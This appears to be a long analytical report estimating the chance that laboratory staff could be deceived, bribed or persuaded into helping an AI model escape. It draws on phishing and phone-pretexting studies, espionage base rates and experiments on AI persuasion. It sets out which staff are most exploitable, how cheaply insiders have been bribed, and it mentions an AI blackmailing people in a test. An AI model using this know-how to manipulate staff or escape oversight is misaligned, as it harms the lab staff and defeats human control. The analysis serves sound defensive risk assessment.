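Bullée and colleagues conclude that a warning helps only in the short term. Their results suggest that the benefit had gone within two weeks, but the groups were tiny and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (about 2% to 38% for the one-week group and 28% to 79% for the two-week group). The groups also came from different research departments, and nobody received a call at both intervals. The researchers counted anyone who couldn't remember the leaflet as unwarned, which may have moved the least attentive people into the comparison group and made the warning look more effective than it was.

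*Psychological manipulation*, Bullée's later CREST summary, reports that compliance with the software request was 40% without a warning and 17% with one. The improvement disappeared when more time passed between the warning and the test. It is therefore fairly credible that the effect of a warning fades, but how quickly is uncertain.

### Password calls at the American tax agency

Auditors at the US Treasury made a longer series of calls to staff at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes. They posed as the computer help desk and asked each employee to give their username and change their password to one the caller suggested. In August 2001, 71 of 100 employees agreed. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *While Progress Has Been Made, Managers and Employees Are Still Susceptible* (2005) reports that 35 of 100 agreed in December 2004. The auditors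 called this an improvement of about 50%. When they repeated the test in 2007, 61 of 102 employees agreed, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Baucus Concerned With Computer Security Violations at IRS*.

The timing of the calls may explain part of the dip. The IRS held a computer security awareness week from 29 November to 3 December 2004, and the auditors tested its staff that December. If the effect of a warning fades within weeks, 35% could be the rate soon after a warning and 60% to 70% the rate at other times. The auditors do not suggest this explanation, and three tests are too few to confirm it.

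Some employees looked for the caller's name in the agency's directory, failed to find it and changed their passwords anyway. Others hesitated and asked their managers, who told them to go ahead. CBS News reported that in the 2007 test, only eight of the 102 employees contacted the inspector general or the security office to check whether the caller was genuine.

The auditors picked their 2004 sample by judgement, not at random, and left out the agency's technology and security staff. The results therefore don't cover the administrators whose help might be most useful to an escaping AI.

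### Telephone studies with lower rates

Other telephone studies have found much lower rates, partly because of how they counted. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues had a machine dial 3,000 work numbers at Arizona State University. It played a recorded message and asked for the last four digits of the person's Social Security number, which American institutions use to check identity. They estimate that this fooled 111 people, or 3.7% of the 3,000.

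However, most of those calls reached voicemail. Only 256 people continued past the first message, and the 111 make up 43% of them. Some people listened to the message and hung up, so the rate among everyone who listened must be between 3.7% and 43%. The 43% is close to the 46% at Twente, where the researchers counted only people who answered the phone.

The claimed source of the call also mattered. Calls that claimed to come from a department of the university fooled 6.5% of the people dialled, compared with 0.5% for similar calls that claimed to come from the tax authority. An AI that a laboratory uses every day is already inside the organisation, so it may have the same advantage without impersonating anyone.

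More recent figures are of limited use. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual analysis of security breaches, gives a median success rate of about 2% for simulated attacks by phone, compared with 1.4% for email. The phone figure is based on only 35 campaigns, against 8,395 for email, and it combines voice calls, text messages and emails that ask people to call a number. Verizon says it struggled to find companies that run such simulations.

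*An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) found the opposite order, with success rates of 48.3% for email and 6.6% for voice calls. Its percentages are consistent with about 12 people per scenario, so one weak script could have produced this result. The study attributes one of its low rates to a poor scenario.

The largest recent experiment is a survey, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026), which presented 4,100 American adults with recordings or transcripts of scam calls. Overall compliance was 16.5%. For calls about a relative in distress, the most effective kind, up to 36% said they would or might comply. But people may act differently on a real call than they say they would, and these scams targeted private individuals rather than employees at work.

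### Recovering p from a team's success rate

Professional testers sometimes say that they always get in. This can be true even where most employees would refuse, because a team approaches one person after another until someone agrees. The team then reports a successful break-in to the client, whether it took one attempt or ten.

The formula for at least one success can be run backwards to find p. Suppose a team succeeds in a share S of its engagements and is prepared to approach up to m people in each. Then

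S = 1 − (1 − p)^m, so p = 1 − (1 − S)^(1/m)

If the team succeeds in 90% of engagements and approaches up to ten people in each, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.1. The chance that one person refuses is the tenth root of 0.1, or 0.794, so p, the chance that one person complies, is about 21%. The table gives p for other success rates and numbers of people.

| Most people approached per engagement | p if the team succeeds in 50% | p if it succeeds in 90% | p if it succeeds in 99% |
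| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 13% | 37% | 60% |
| 10 | 7% | 21% | 37% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 4.5% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 4.5% |

A team willing to try 100 employees may get in 99% of the time even if those employees refuse more than 95% of the time.

A perfect record can only set a minimum for p, because the formula would return 100% if the record were entered directly. If a team has succeeded in all of its 20 engagements, its true success rate is probably at least 86% (with 95% confidence). That means p is at least 18% if the team approached up to ten people each time, and at least 4% if it approached up to 50.

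Counting the approaches actually made is better, if the testers recorded them. Suppose each approach has a 21% chance of success, and a team carries out ten engagements in which it is prepared to approach 100 people altogether. It would expect to succeed in nine engagements and approach only about 44 people, because it stops early in most of them. Dividing nine successes by 44 approaches gives about 20%, which is close to the true rate. Dividing by 100 gives 9%, which is less than half the true rate.

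The recovered value may be too high for a typical employee, because testers pick the people who seem most likely to help and learn from each refusal, although an AI could do the same. Differences between organisations bias it downwards. For example, if everyone at nine companies out of ten has a 50% chance of agreeing, and nobody at the tenth ever agrees, the team succeeds in about 90% of its engagements. The formula then gives 21%, but the true average is 45%.

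The success rate must also count only the break-ins that depended on a person, because a team may get in through a software flaw or an unlocked door. Verizon notes that some tests start by giving the testers access to a system. Success in those tests may not involve persuading anyone.

### Real break-ins through the help desk

Deceiving one employee can be enough for criminals to get in. In February 2026, a caller who claimed to be from the IT department tricked a customer-service employee at Odido, a Dutch telecoms company, into giving up a login. According to NL Times' *Odido only noticed theft of 6.2 million people's data when hackers informed them* (2026), Odido blocked the account within an hour, but the thieves had already downloaded the data of millions of customers. The company first concluded that nothing was missing and learned of the theft two days later, when the thieves got in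 touch. Antoniuk's *Dutch police trace Odido telco cyberattack to suspected local accomplice* reports an early police account that refers to "employees", but Odido's chief executive describes a single employee and a single account.

The American cleaning-products company Clorox is suing Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, over an intrusion in August 2023. The Record reports that Clorox puts its losses at $380 million and accuses Cognizant's staff of repeatedly giving out logins. Insurance Journal (2025) describes partial transcripts in which staff reset passwords without checking who was calling. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it reasonably performed.

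We can't calculate p from either case, because nobody outside the criminal groups knows how many calls they made. If the group that attacked Odido had called five people to get one login, p would be around 20%, but if it had called 500, p would be around 0.2%. *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* (Whittaker, 2026) names Google, Cisco, Charter and RingCentral as companies that callers breached in similar ways, but there is no matching list of companies where such calls failed. Some calls do fail. *Fake IT callers steal data from hospitals and law firms* (IntelFusions, 2026), summarising research by the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that attackers sometimes return to an organisation weeks after a failed attempt.

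Industry statistics can be mistaken for success rates. Google Cloud reports in M-Trends 2026 that voice phishing accounted for 23% of cloud-related security incidents. That is a share of incidents, not of calls, so it could stay the same if criminals made twice as many calls and succeeded half as often.

### A range for live contact

For a request made in a live conversation, such as to change a password or install software, a reasonable range for p is 5% to 60%, with 30% as a middle value. The high end is about the rate for office keys at Twente and for passwords at the IRS in 2007. The middle value is slightly below the 35% that IRS auditors found in 2004, because laboratory staff may be more alert to security. The low end is below the 9% for Twente staff who had been warned a week earlier, because that rate comes from one person out of 11 and a laboratory may have stricter checks.

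The middle value of 30% for live tests is 15 times the 2% for phishing emails, partly because the live tests leave out people who never answered. In Hydari and colleagues' phishing study, staff gave a password in response to about 9% of the emails they opened. That is still well below 30%, which suggests that a conversation is more persuasive than a message, though the two kinds of test also asked for different things.

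At these rates, even a short access list leaves a large risk. If an AI tries each of three people once and they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 14% at the low rate, 66% at the middle rate and 94% at the high rate. With 20 people, it is 64% even at the low rate.

This range rests on far less evidence than the one for phishing. The live tests involved roughly 500 people at one Dutch university and one American tax agency, and most were very small or took place before 2010. None asked anyone to copy model weights or approve a change to important code, and staff would probably refuse such requests more often. But the testers had only a few minutes with each person, whereas Verizon describes spies who build relationships with their targets over a long time. The true rate for a particular laboratory could easily be several times higher or lower than 30%. A laboratory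 that phoned 100 of its own staff and recorded every refusal would have a sample about as large as any of these live tests and more relevant to its own risk.

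## Base rates from insider cases

Phishing simulations and test calls measure how often people help by mistake. An employer can't easily test how often people help knowingly, because it would have to offer staff a believable chance to betray it and count who accepted. The evidence comes instead from people who betrayed an employer and got caught, and it gives a rate per person-year rather than per attempt.

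The longest record of insider cases is a database of Americans who spied or tried to, kept by the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), part of the US Defense Department. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 people who committed espionage-related offences in that period. Most of them passed or tried to pass secrets to a foreign government, but it also covers leaks to the press, breaches of export controls and theft of trade secrets. It includes people who defected or died before a trial if the evidence against them was clear.

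### Volunteers, recruits and motives

Of the 209 spies, 120 volunteered, 87 were recruited, and two are unknown. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87, and friends or relatives recruited the other 30. Heuer's *The Insider Espionage Threat* covers only spies who held a security clearance (official permission to see classified information). About 75% of those arrested over a 20-year period had either volunteered or joined a close friend who had. Heuer's explanation is that a foreign buyer has to search in secret for one of the very few cleared Americans willing to sell.

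An AI looking for help would be in the position of the foreign intelligence service, so the 57 are the closest comparison. The volunteers are also relevant, because an employee who sympathised with an AI might offer help before it asked.

Herbig's researchers also judged each person's main motive, mostly from press reports, court records and books.

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | Total |
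| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Since 1990, divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, have been almost as common a motive as money. Coercion was the main motive in only five cases, all begun before 1980. Blackmail like that in Anthropic's test with Claude Opus 4 may therefore be a poor way to get help from people who hold secrets. But coercion could also be rare in these cases because foreign services seldom tried it, or because people who gave in to threats were harder to catch.

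Some insiders know that what they are doing is forbidden but not whom they are helping. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, sold secrets to a friend and was secretly recorded saying he would go to jail if anyone found out. He thought the information was going to Taiwan, but it went to China. An AI that concealed what it was could get the same kind of help.

### Working out a yearly rate

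The study found 209 offenders over 69 years, or about three a year. If roughly 4 million people held clearances at any time, the rate is 0.75 known offenders per million person-years. At that rate, the chance that any of 20 people with access abuses it within a year is about one in 67,000.

A second PERSEREC study gives a similar figure. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) counted 83 people who took Defense Department material without permission, were arrested after November 1985 and had been convicted by the end of 2017, or about 2.6 a year. The department accounts for about 93% of people with clearances, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. With 93% of 4 million as the denominator, the rate is 0.7 per million a year. The agreement is weak confirmation because the second study grew out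 of the first and many of the same people probably appear in both.

### Correcting for who had access

The number of people with security clearances has changed considerably since 1985. GAO's *The Government's Program for Protecting National Security Information* (1985) put it at 4.3 million in March 1985, excluding the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA. GAO's *Information Security* (1989) reported 3.2 million at the end of 1987, a fall of about 13% since 1985, which would put the 1985 figure at 3.7 million rather than 4.3 million. The Federation of American Scientists later reported an official estimate of 2.4 million that missed some intelligence staff. Its *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* gives a peak of 5.1 million in 2013. GAO reports a higher figure of 5.4 million for October 2022, but this includes people in sensitive posts who may never see a secret. GAO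 also found that more than 60% of the clearance statistics it checked at seven agencies were inaccurate or incomplete.

The choice of clearance count makes little difference. Three cases a year come to 1.25 per million with the lowest count and 0.56 with the highest. The number of offenders has varied more than the number of clearances. In the 1980s, 74 people began spying, which is about seven a year, or roughly 2 per million. Herbig attributes the surge to young servicemen who hoped to make money and usually failed. A change in who held access and what tempted them was enough to roughly triple the yearly number of cases.

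The rate also needs correcting for the 62 offenders who held no clearance when they began. Excluding them and nine others whose status is unknown leaves 138 people and lowers the rate to 0.5 per million. But 17 of the 62 should still be counted, because they resemble the former employees and administrators whom an official access list would miss. Twelve of them sold secrets they remembered or had kept from an earlier job, and five stole classified material they had no permission to see. Adding the 17 back raises the rate to about 0.56 per million.

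The denominator also includes many people who had no access to classified information. ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, reported in its *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) that 4.2 million people were eligible for access in October 2019. Only 2.9 million of them had it, including 1.25 million at the Top Secret level.

Herbig's figures for people who began spying between 1990 and 2015 include 26 with Top Secret clearances and 11 with the lower Secret clearance. Given the clearance counts above, that is 0.8 a year per million Top Secret holders and about 0.25 per million Secret holders. Known spies were about three times as common in the group with access to more valuable secrets. The rate could be much higher for some Top Secret holders. If only a tenth of them handled anything a foreign government would pay for, and all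 the spies came from that tenth, its rate would be 8 per million. People who can copy the weights of a leading AI model would belong in that tenth.

### Correcting for people who were never caught

Herbig says other cases undoubtedly remain undiscovered. The ways the known cases came to light give some idea of how easily others could stay hidden. The researchers recorded 258 methods of detection, sometimes several for one person, including surveillance (83), tips (71) and confessions (24). Luck also played a part, as when the FBI found Bergersen because his friend's name was in an address book that agents came across while investigating someone else.

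Detection could also take decades. Of the 209 offenders, 56 spied for at least five years. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer who passed documents to Israel, stopped in 1985, and the FBI arrested him in 2008. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, but the FBI learned about her only in 2002, from another spy she had recruited. The study would not include anyone who began spying near the end of the period it covers and went undetected for as long as they did.

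None of this shows how many spies were never caught, so any multiplier for undetected cases is a judgement. Multiplying the rate by 10 assumes that nine out of ten offenders remain unknown. Multiplying it by 100 for undetected cases alone would imply nearly 21,000 American offenders since 1947, which is hard to reconcile with Heuer's account of how hard it is for buyers to find a seller. A multiplier of 100 is more plausible if it combines a factor of 10 for undetected cases with another factor of 10 for the small share of people who have valuable access.

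| Rate | 20 people for one year | 200 people for one year | 200 people for ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 per million (known cases) | 0.0015% | 0.015% | 0.15% |
| 7.5 per million (multiplied by 10) | 0.015% | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| 75 per million (multiplied by 100) | 0.15% | 1.5% | 14% |

These yearly figures already allow for the chance of an attempt.

### Grimes's model of leaks

A different estimate comes from secrets that insiders exposed. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know how long a large conspiracy could last before somebody talked. The model gives the chance that a secret leaks within t years as

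L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the chance that any given one of them exposes it in a year, on purpose or by accident. The second part is the basic formula for φ, the chance that at least one of the N people exposes it in a year. The first part treats φ as the average number of leaks per year and extends it over t years.

To estimate p, Grimes took three real secrets and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. Setting L to one half and solving for p gives

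p = 1 − (1 − 0.693/t)^(1/N)

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | p per million people per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSA's PRISM internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study, which left men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI's faulty forensic science | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest figure, about 4 in a million, to give the supposed conspirators the best chance of staying hidden. For 200 people, that figure implies a 0.08% chance of a leak each year, while the FBI figure implies nearly 5%.

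The lowest figure is about five times the uncorrected espionage rate, but this apparent rough agreement deserves little weight. Hagen (2022), a philosopher, reviews the evidence in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* and calls Grimes's study "seriously flawed in multiple ways". Some of the flaws make the estimate too high, and others make it too low.

The most basic objection is that all three secrets came out. Counting secrets that were kept would lower the rate, but nobody knows how many there are. One leak among 30,000 people over six years is one per 180,000 person-years, or 5.6 per million. If another 99 programmes of the same size and age had stayed secret, the true rate would be 0.056 per million.

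The headcounts, on the other hand, make the rate look too low for an estimate of AI escape. For PRISM, Grimes counted the entire staff of the NSA, though far fewer people would have known about the programme. If 1,000 people knew, p rises from 4 to about 123 per million. Grimes acknowledges that the headcount is too large and chose it deliberately.

Hagen also disputes the assumption that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. Before Edward Snowden revealed PRISM in 2013, an AT&T technician and two NSA employees had already disclosed related surveillance, with little effect. Snowden had documents proving that PRISM existed. Grimes's rate therefore measures successful exposure, and the rate of attempts must be higher. This matters for AI escape because someone who copies a model's weights doesn't need to convince the public of anything.

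Another philosopher, Dentith, objects that the people who exposed the three secrets were not conspirators. Snowden, for example, discovered the surveillance but had not helped design it. Hagen replies that all three at least worked inside the institutions. That is enough here, because n includes everyone with access, whether or not they support what their employer is doing.

*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader comment, pointed out that Grimes's formula fails when the number of people changes over time. In the original graphs, the chance that a secret had already leaked could go down as conspirators died. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this and noted that the main results still stood, since they assume a constant number of people. Another commenter argued that nobody could derive a general value of p from three cases when one was more than 50 times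 the others. The journal's editor answered that three estimates were better than none. Both are right, so Grimes's model supports a range from well under 1 to a few hundred per million, which is hardly narrower than the range from espionage.

### Bribed support staff

Many people with commercially valuable access have faced much less scrutiny than people with security clearances, who have passed a background check and risk prison if they misuse their access. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer-support agents to copy customers' personal data. The criminals then demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused to pay.

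Coinbase said the theft affected less than 1% of its monthly active customers. That percentage can't serve as p because it is a share of customers, not staff. Coinbase's announcement included none of the figures needed to calculate a rate for staff. A rate per attempt would require the number of agents the criminals approached and the number who accepted. A yearly rate would require the number who had access to the records and for how long.

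Even so, the rate could easily be far above the espionage rate. If 2,000 agents had access for a year and five took bribes, the rate would be 0.25% per person-year, more than 3,000 times the uncorrected espionage rate. This figure would overstate the industry average, since it comes from a company where the bribes worked.

The case is most relevant to people outside a laboratory's core staff. In the imaginary laboratory where 200 people could get the weights copied, 40 worked at the help desk and 20 were contractors or outside evaluators. At a rate of 0.25% a year each, those 60 people would create a 14% chance of at least one betrayal in a year. The other 140 would add only about 1%, even at the highest rate in the espionage table.

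The bribes in Herbig's cases were often small, so an AI would not need much money to make a tempting offer. James Fondren, a retired air force officer who later returned to a Pentagon job, received between $800 and $1,500 for each report he wrote for a Chinese contact. Brian Orr, a computer engineer, sold data about the network that controls American military satellites to an undercover FBI agent for $5,000. Of the 50 people who began after 1990 and whose payments are known, 34 received nothing, though some were caught before anyone could pay them and others didn't want money.

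### Thefts from AI developers

The clearest case of insider theft at an AI developer is Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. While pursuing ventures in China, he had copied confidential files about the chips and software Google uses to train AI models. The files did not include a model's weights. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer for allegedly stealing trade secrets, but a lawsuit alone doesn't establish that a theft took place.

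People with permission to use weights have leaked them without being recruited by a foreign government. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer had leaked one of its older models. Neither leak led to an escape, since no AI was trying to get out.

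These leaks don't give a reliable rate either. The researchers in Meta's case were outsiders, and leaking a model that many people already had probably felt less serious than stealing a lab's most closely guarded one. But the leaks make it unwise to assume that AI staff are as trustworthy as people with Top Secret clearances.

Even if the leading laboratories had no recorded thefts, the true rate of theft would remain uncertain. If 1,500 people had access to weights for four years and none stole them, that would be 6,000 person-years without a theft. The true rate could still be as high as 500 per million person-years (with 95% confidence), nearly 700 times the uncorrected espionage rate.

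For carefully vetted laboratory staff, 75 cases per million person-years is a reasonable working estimate of how often someone would knowingly help an AI escape. This estimate allows for undetected cases and for the value of what these staff can access. The range runs from 0.75 per million, the rate based on known espionage, to 500 per million, a rate that a record with no known cases could not rule out. For support staff and contractors, even 500 per million may be too low.

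### Comparing betrayal with deception

The middle values for the chance of being fooled were 2% per phishing email and 30% per live conversation. The rate of knowing betrayal was 0.75 to 500 per million people a year, or 0.000075% to 0.05%. The phishing figure is 40 times the highest betrayal rate and about 27,000 times the lowest.

The phishing rate applies to people who received a lure, while the espionage rate applies to everyone with a clearance, most of whom foreign services never approached. Dividing one rate by the other therefore doesn't show how much more easily people can be fooled than corrupted.

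A direct comparison with phishing would require knowing how many people foreign intelligence services approached, which is unknown. They recruited 57 of the known offenders, or about 0.8 a year. If they approached 40 cleared Americans each year, about 2% agreed, the same as the rate for phishing, but if they approached 4,000, only about 0.02% did. Spies also choose their targets carefully, so an AI that asked everyone might succeed less often per attempt. But it could make far more attempts than any spy, and if people stayed loyal mainly because nobody asked them, the low yearly rate is weak evidence that they would refuse an AI.

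The gap still matters because the right rate depends on whether someone could be deceived into performing the enabling act. Suppose an AI sends one lure to each of 200 people who can perform it. If deception could work, the chance that at least one of them performs the act is about 98% at the middle phishing rate. The chance that at least one knowingly helps, at 75 per million people per year, is 1.5% over a whole year, so it barely affects the total. If nobody could perform the act without understanding it, the 98% no longer applies and the 1.5% is most of the risk.

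Cutting the number of people with access from 200 to 20 lowers the chance of a successful deception by a factor of three, from 98% to 33%, and the chance of a knowing betrayal by a factor of ten, from 1.5% to 0.15%.

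## How far an AI manipulator changes the rates

The rates for deception and betrayal all come from human attackers. Testers, auditors and criminals sent the messages and made the calls, and foreign intelligence officers did the recruiting. An AI might do better or worse. A multiplier can correct for the difference, where 2 means an AI succeeds about twice as often as a person would.

The most useful experiments have an AI and a person make the same request of similar people. Many studies instead compare people an AI tried to persuade with people who received no persuasion. They show that the AI has an effect, but a person might have had a larger effect.

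### Opinions and donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of human and AI persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held text conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the first three, the partner argued for a position on British policy, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included four world debating champions, and the best could win £1,000. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

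| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's effect in the same experiment (points) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 12.9 | 2.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 12.8 | 1.8 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 12.8 | 1.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 12.9 | 1.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 13.8 | 1.4 |

The relevant ratio depends on who produced the base rate. The callers in the Twente experiment were students, who probably persuade about as well as ordinary online workers. Criminals who phone help desks for a living are more like the canvassers.

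The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would matter to a political campaign, but it does little to protect a laboratory, because someone can approve code or give up a credential within minutes of being persuaded.

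In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase achieved by canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The share of people who gave anything is a closer match to an enabling act, which a person either does or doesn't do. On that measure the AI beat the canvassers by only 6 percentage points, and much of its advantage came from larger gifts.

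### Petitions and apps

Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations averaged seven minutes and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one of the paper's two studies and 19.7 in the other, compared with chats on a neutral topic.

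The versions of the AI that changed the most minds did not win the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second. These samples are too small to rule out a moderate correlation. Still, packing a conversation with facts was the most effective way to change opinions and the least effective of eight approaches at getting signatures. The AI's lead over debaters is therefore a poor guide to how often it could get someone to perform an enabling act.

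The study had no human persuaders. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues reviewed other petition experiments and found that the AI's effects were comparable to, and often larger than, those of methods such as face-to-face canvassing, but the experiments they reviewed varied widely.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model argued for a choice about public policy, money or health, and could change both people's beliefs and their behaviour. Its success varied by topic and country, so a multiplier measured with petitions in Britain might not hold for engineers in California.

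The closest experiment to an enabling act is much smaller. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied scams in which criminals befriend people online before taking their money. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human partners with 18% (about four).

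That ratio of 2.6 probably overstates the AI's advantage over human manipulators. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not practised scammers, and they recommended a different app. At Twente, 46% of researchers who had received no warning ran an unfamiliar program after a student phoned them for a few minutes. A skilled AI with a week to build trust did no better, although the requests and the people were different.

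### Secrets

A person can enable an escape by revealing a secret, such as a credential. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen describes research by the AI Security Institute in which 16,000 people played games of deception with AI systems. The players had an incentive not to share information if they thought their partner was an AI. Gausen reports that the systems were "superhuman" at extracting secrets.

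This result is relevant because the players had a reason to be careful, as laboratory staff do. But a secret in a game is worth less than a real password, and nobody risks their job by revealing it. Gausen gives no success rates for either the AI or people, so the finding supports a multiplier above 1 but doesn't show how large it is.

### Phishing emails written by AI

An early experiment suggested that AI could match human experts at phishing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 people, mostly recruited around universities. An ordinary scam email got clicks from 12% of recipients. Emails written by human experts got clicks from 54%, as did emails that AI researched and wrote entirely on its own. When a person helped the AI, the rate was 56%.

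Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the AI's emails could be anywhere from 35% to 72%. The volunteers had also agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, which may have made them more likely to click. The comparison with experts was uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI wrote one for each person. A journal article, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same figures, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

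Later experiments involved far more people. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), AI-written emails to about 9,000 employees of an educational organisation worked as well as human-written ones, and sometimes better. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 university staff, varying who wrote the email and whether it was personalised.

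| Email | Share who clicked |
| --- | --- |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 4.1% |
| Personal, written by AI | 10.0% |
| Personal, written by people | 24.2% |

Having an AI write the email made no real difference when everyone got the same text. Personal details made emails more effective, and people used them better than the AI did. The human result comes from only 99 emails, but even the low end of its 95% confidence interval, about 17%, is well above the AI's 10%.

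The AI probably did worse because Czybik and colleagues used models small enough to run on a single graphics card. *AI Goes Phishing*, an account by BIFOLD, the institute behind the study, argues that stronger models would get more clicks. It adds that the staff had received security training and knew about the study. The best models of late 2026 may well match people at phishing, but no experiment of similar size has tested them.

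Even the small models removed the main limit on personalised attacks, the labour of writing them. The researchers took nearly 12 hours to write 100 emails by hand, or about seven minutes each, while the AI took about 45 seconds per email at a cost of about three cents. In a separate check, the university's spam filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails from the study, so filtering may give little protection against messages like these.

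A more detailed message is not always more convincing. The people with the most public information about them clicked least often, partly because the models turned long profiles into vaguer emails. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails with four levels of detail about their workplace. Here, though, the odds that someone said they would click rose 28% with each added level, roughly doubling from the lowest to the highest, but wrong details made people suspicious.

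The participants were answering a survey and knew the emails were fake. But an AI working inside a laboratory would have less trouble getting details right, since it may already read the staff's code, documents and messages. Francia and colleagues also found that, as the emails became more personal, people who didn't intend to click were more likely to delete them and less likely to report them. An AI's lure might therefore circulate longer before anyone reports it.

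### The AI-box role-plays

Before any of these experiments, people tried to settle the question with a game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, devised the AI-box experiment in 2002. One player acts as a confined AI and the other as a gatekeeper who can release it. They exchange typed messages for at least two hours, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to let the AI out.

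Yudkowsky's rules favour the gatekeeper, who may answer every message with a single letter or do something else during the game. In 2013 a pseudonymous player, Tuxedage, banned both in a stricter version, described in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Tuxedage was the gatekeeper in one of the two wins mentioned in that title.

Yudkowsky won three of five known games as the AI. By the end of September 2013, Tuxedage had won one of four. Their combined record is four wins in nine, or 44%, but this rate can't be used as p. Tuxedage describes a win for the AI as a rare exception among many games, most of which nobody has counted. The gatekeepers were volunteers, and some were curious about what could persuade them. The AI players were also self-selected, and by the end of September 2013 Tuxedage was charging $300 a game, plus $450 for a win.

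The players usually kept their conversations secret. Someone who read the record of Tuxedage's win confirmed that the game followed the rules, but outsiders can't tell what persuaded the gatekeeper or whether it would work on anyone else. Most importantly, the gatekeeper only agreed to lose a game, which is much easier than letting out a real AI.

The wins do show that text alone can get a person to give in, even when they have promised to refuse and only have to keep refusing. Tuxedage's gatekeeper later said that, after some thought, they no longer stood by the decision, but by that point a real AI could already have escaped.

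### Helpers who sympathise with the AI

The best-known case of an employee taking an AI's side is Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google. According to *Artificial Influence* (2023), Google asked him in 2022 to investigate whether LaMDA, a conversational model, used discriminatory language. He came to believe it was sentient, said so publicly, and published conversations with it. Google dismissed him for breaking its data-security rules.

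Lemoine knowingly broke his employer's rules out of concern for an AI, but he did not copy the model or try to release it, so this was not an escape. We also can't estimate a rate from his case, since people know about it because it was so unusual. If, to take an invented number, 1,000 employees had each spent a year talking to LaMDA, one such case would be a rate of 1,000 per million person-years, twice the top of the range for knowing betrayal.

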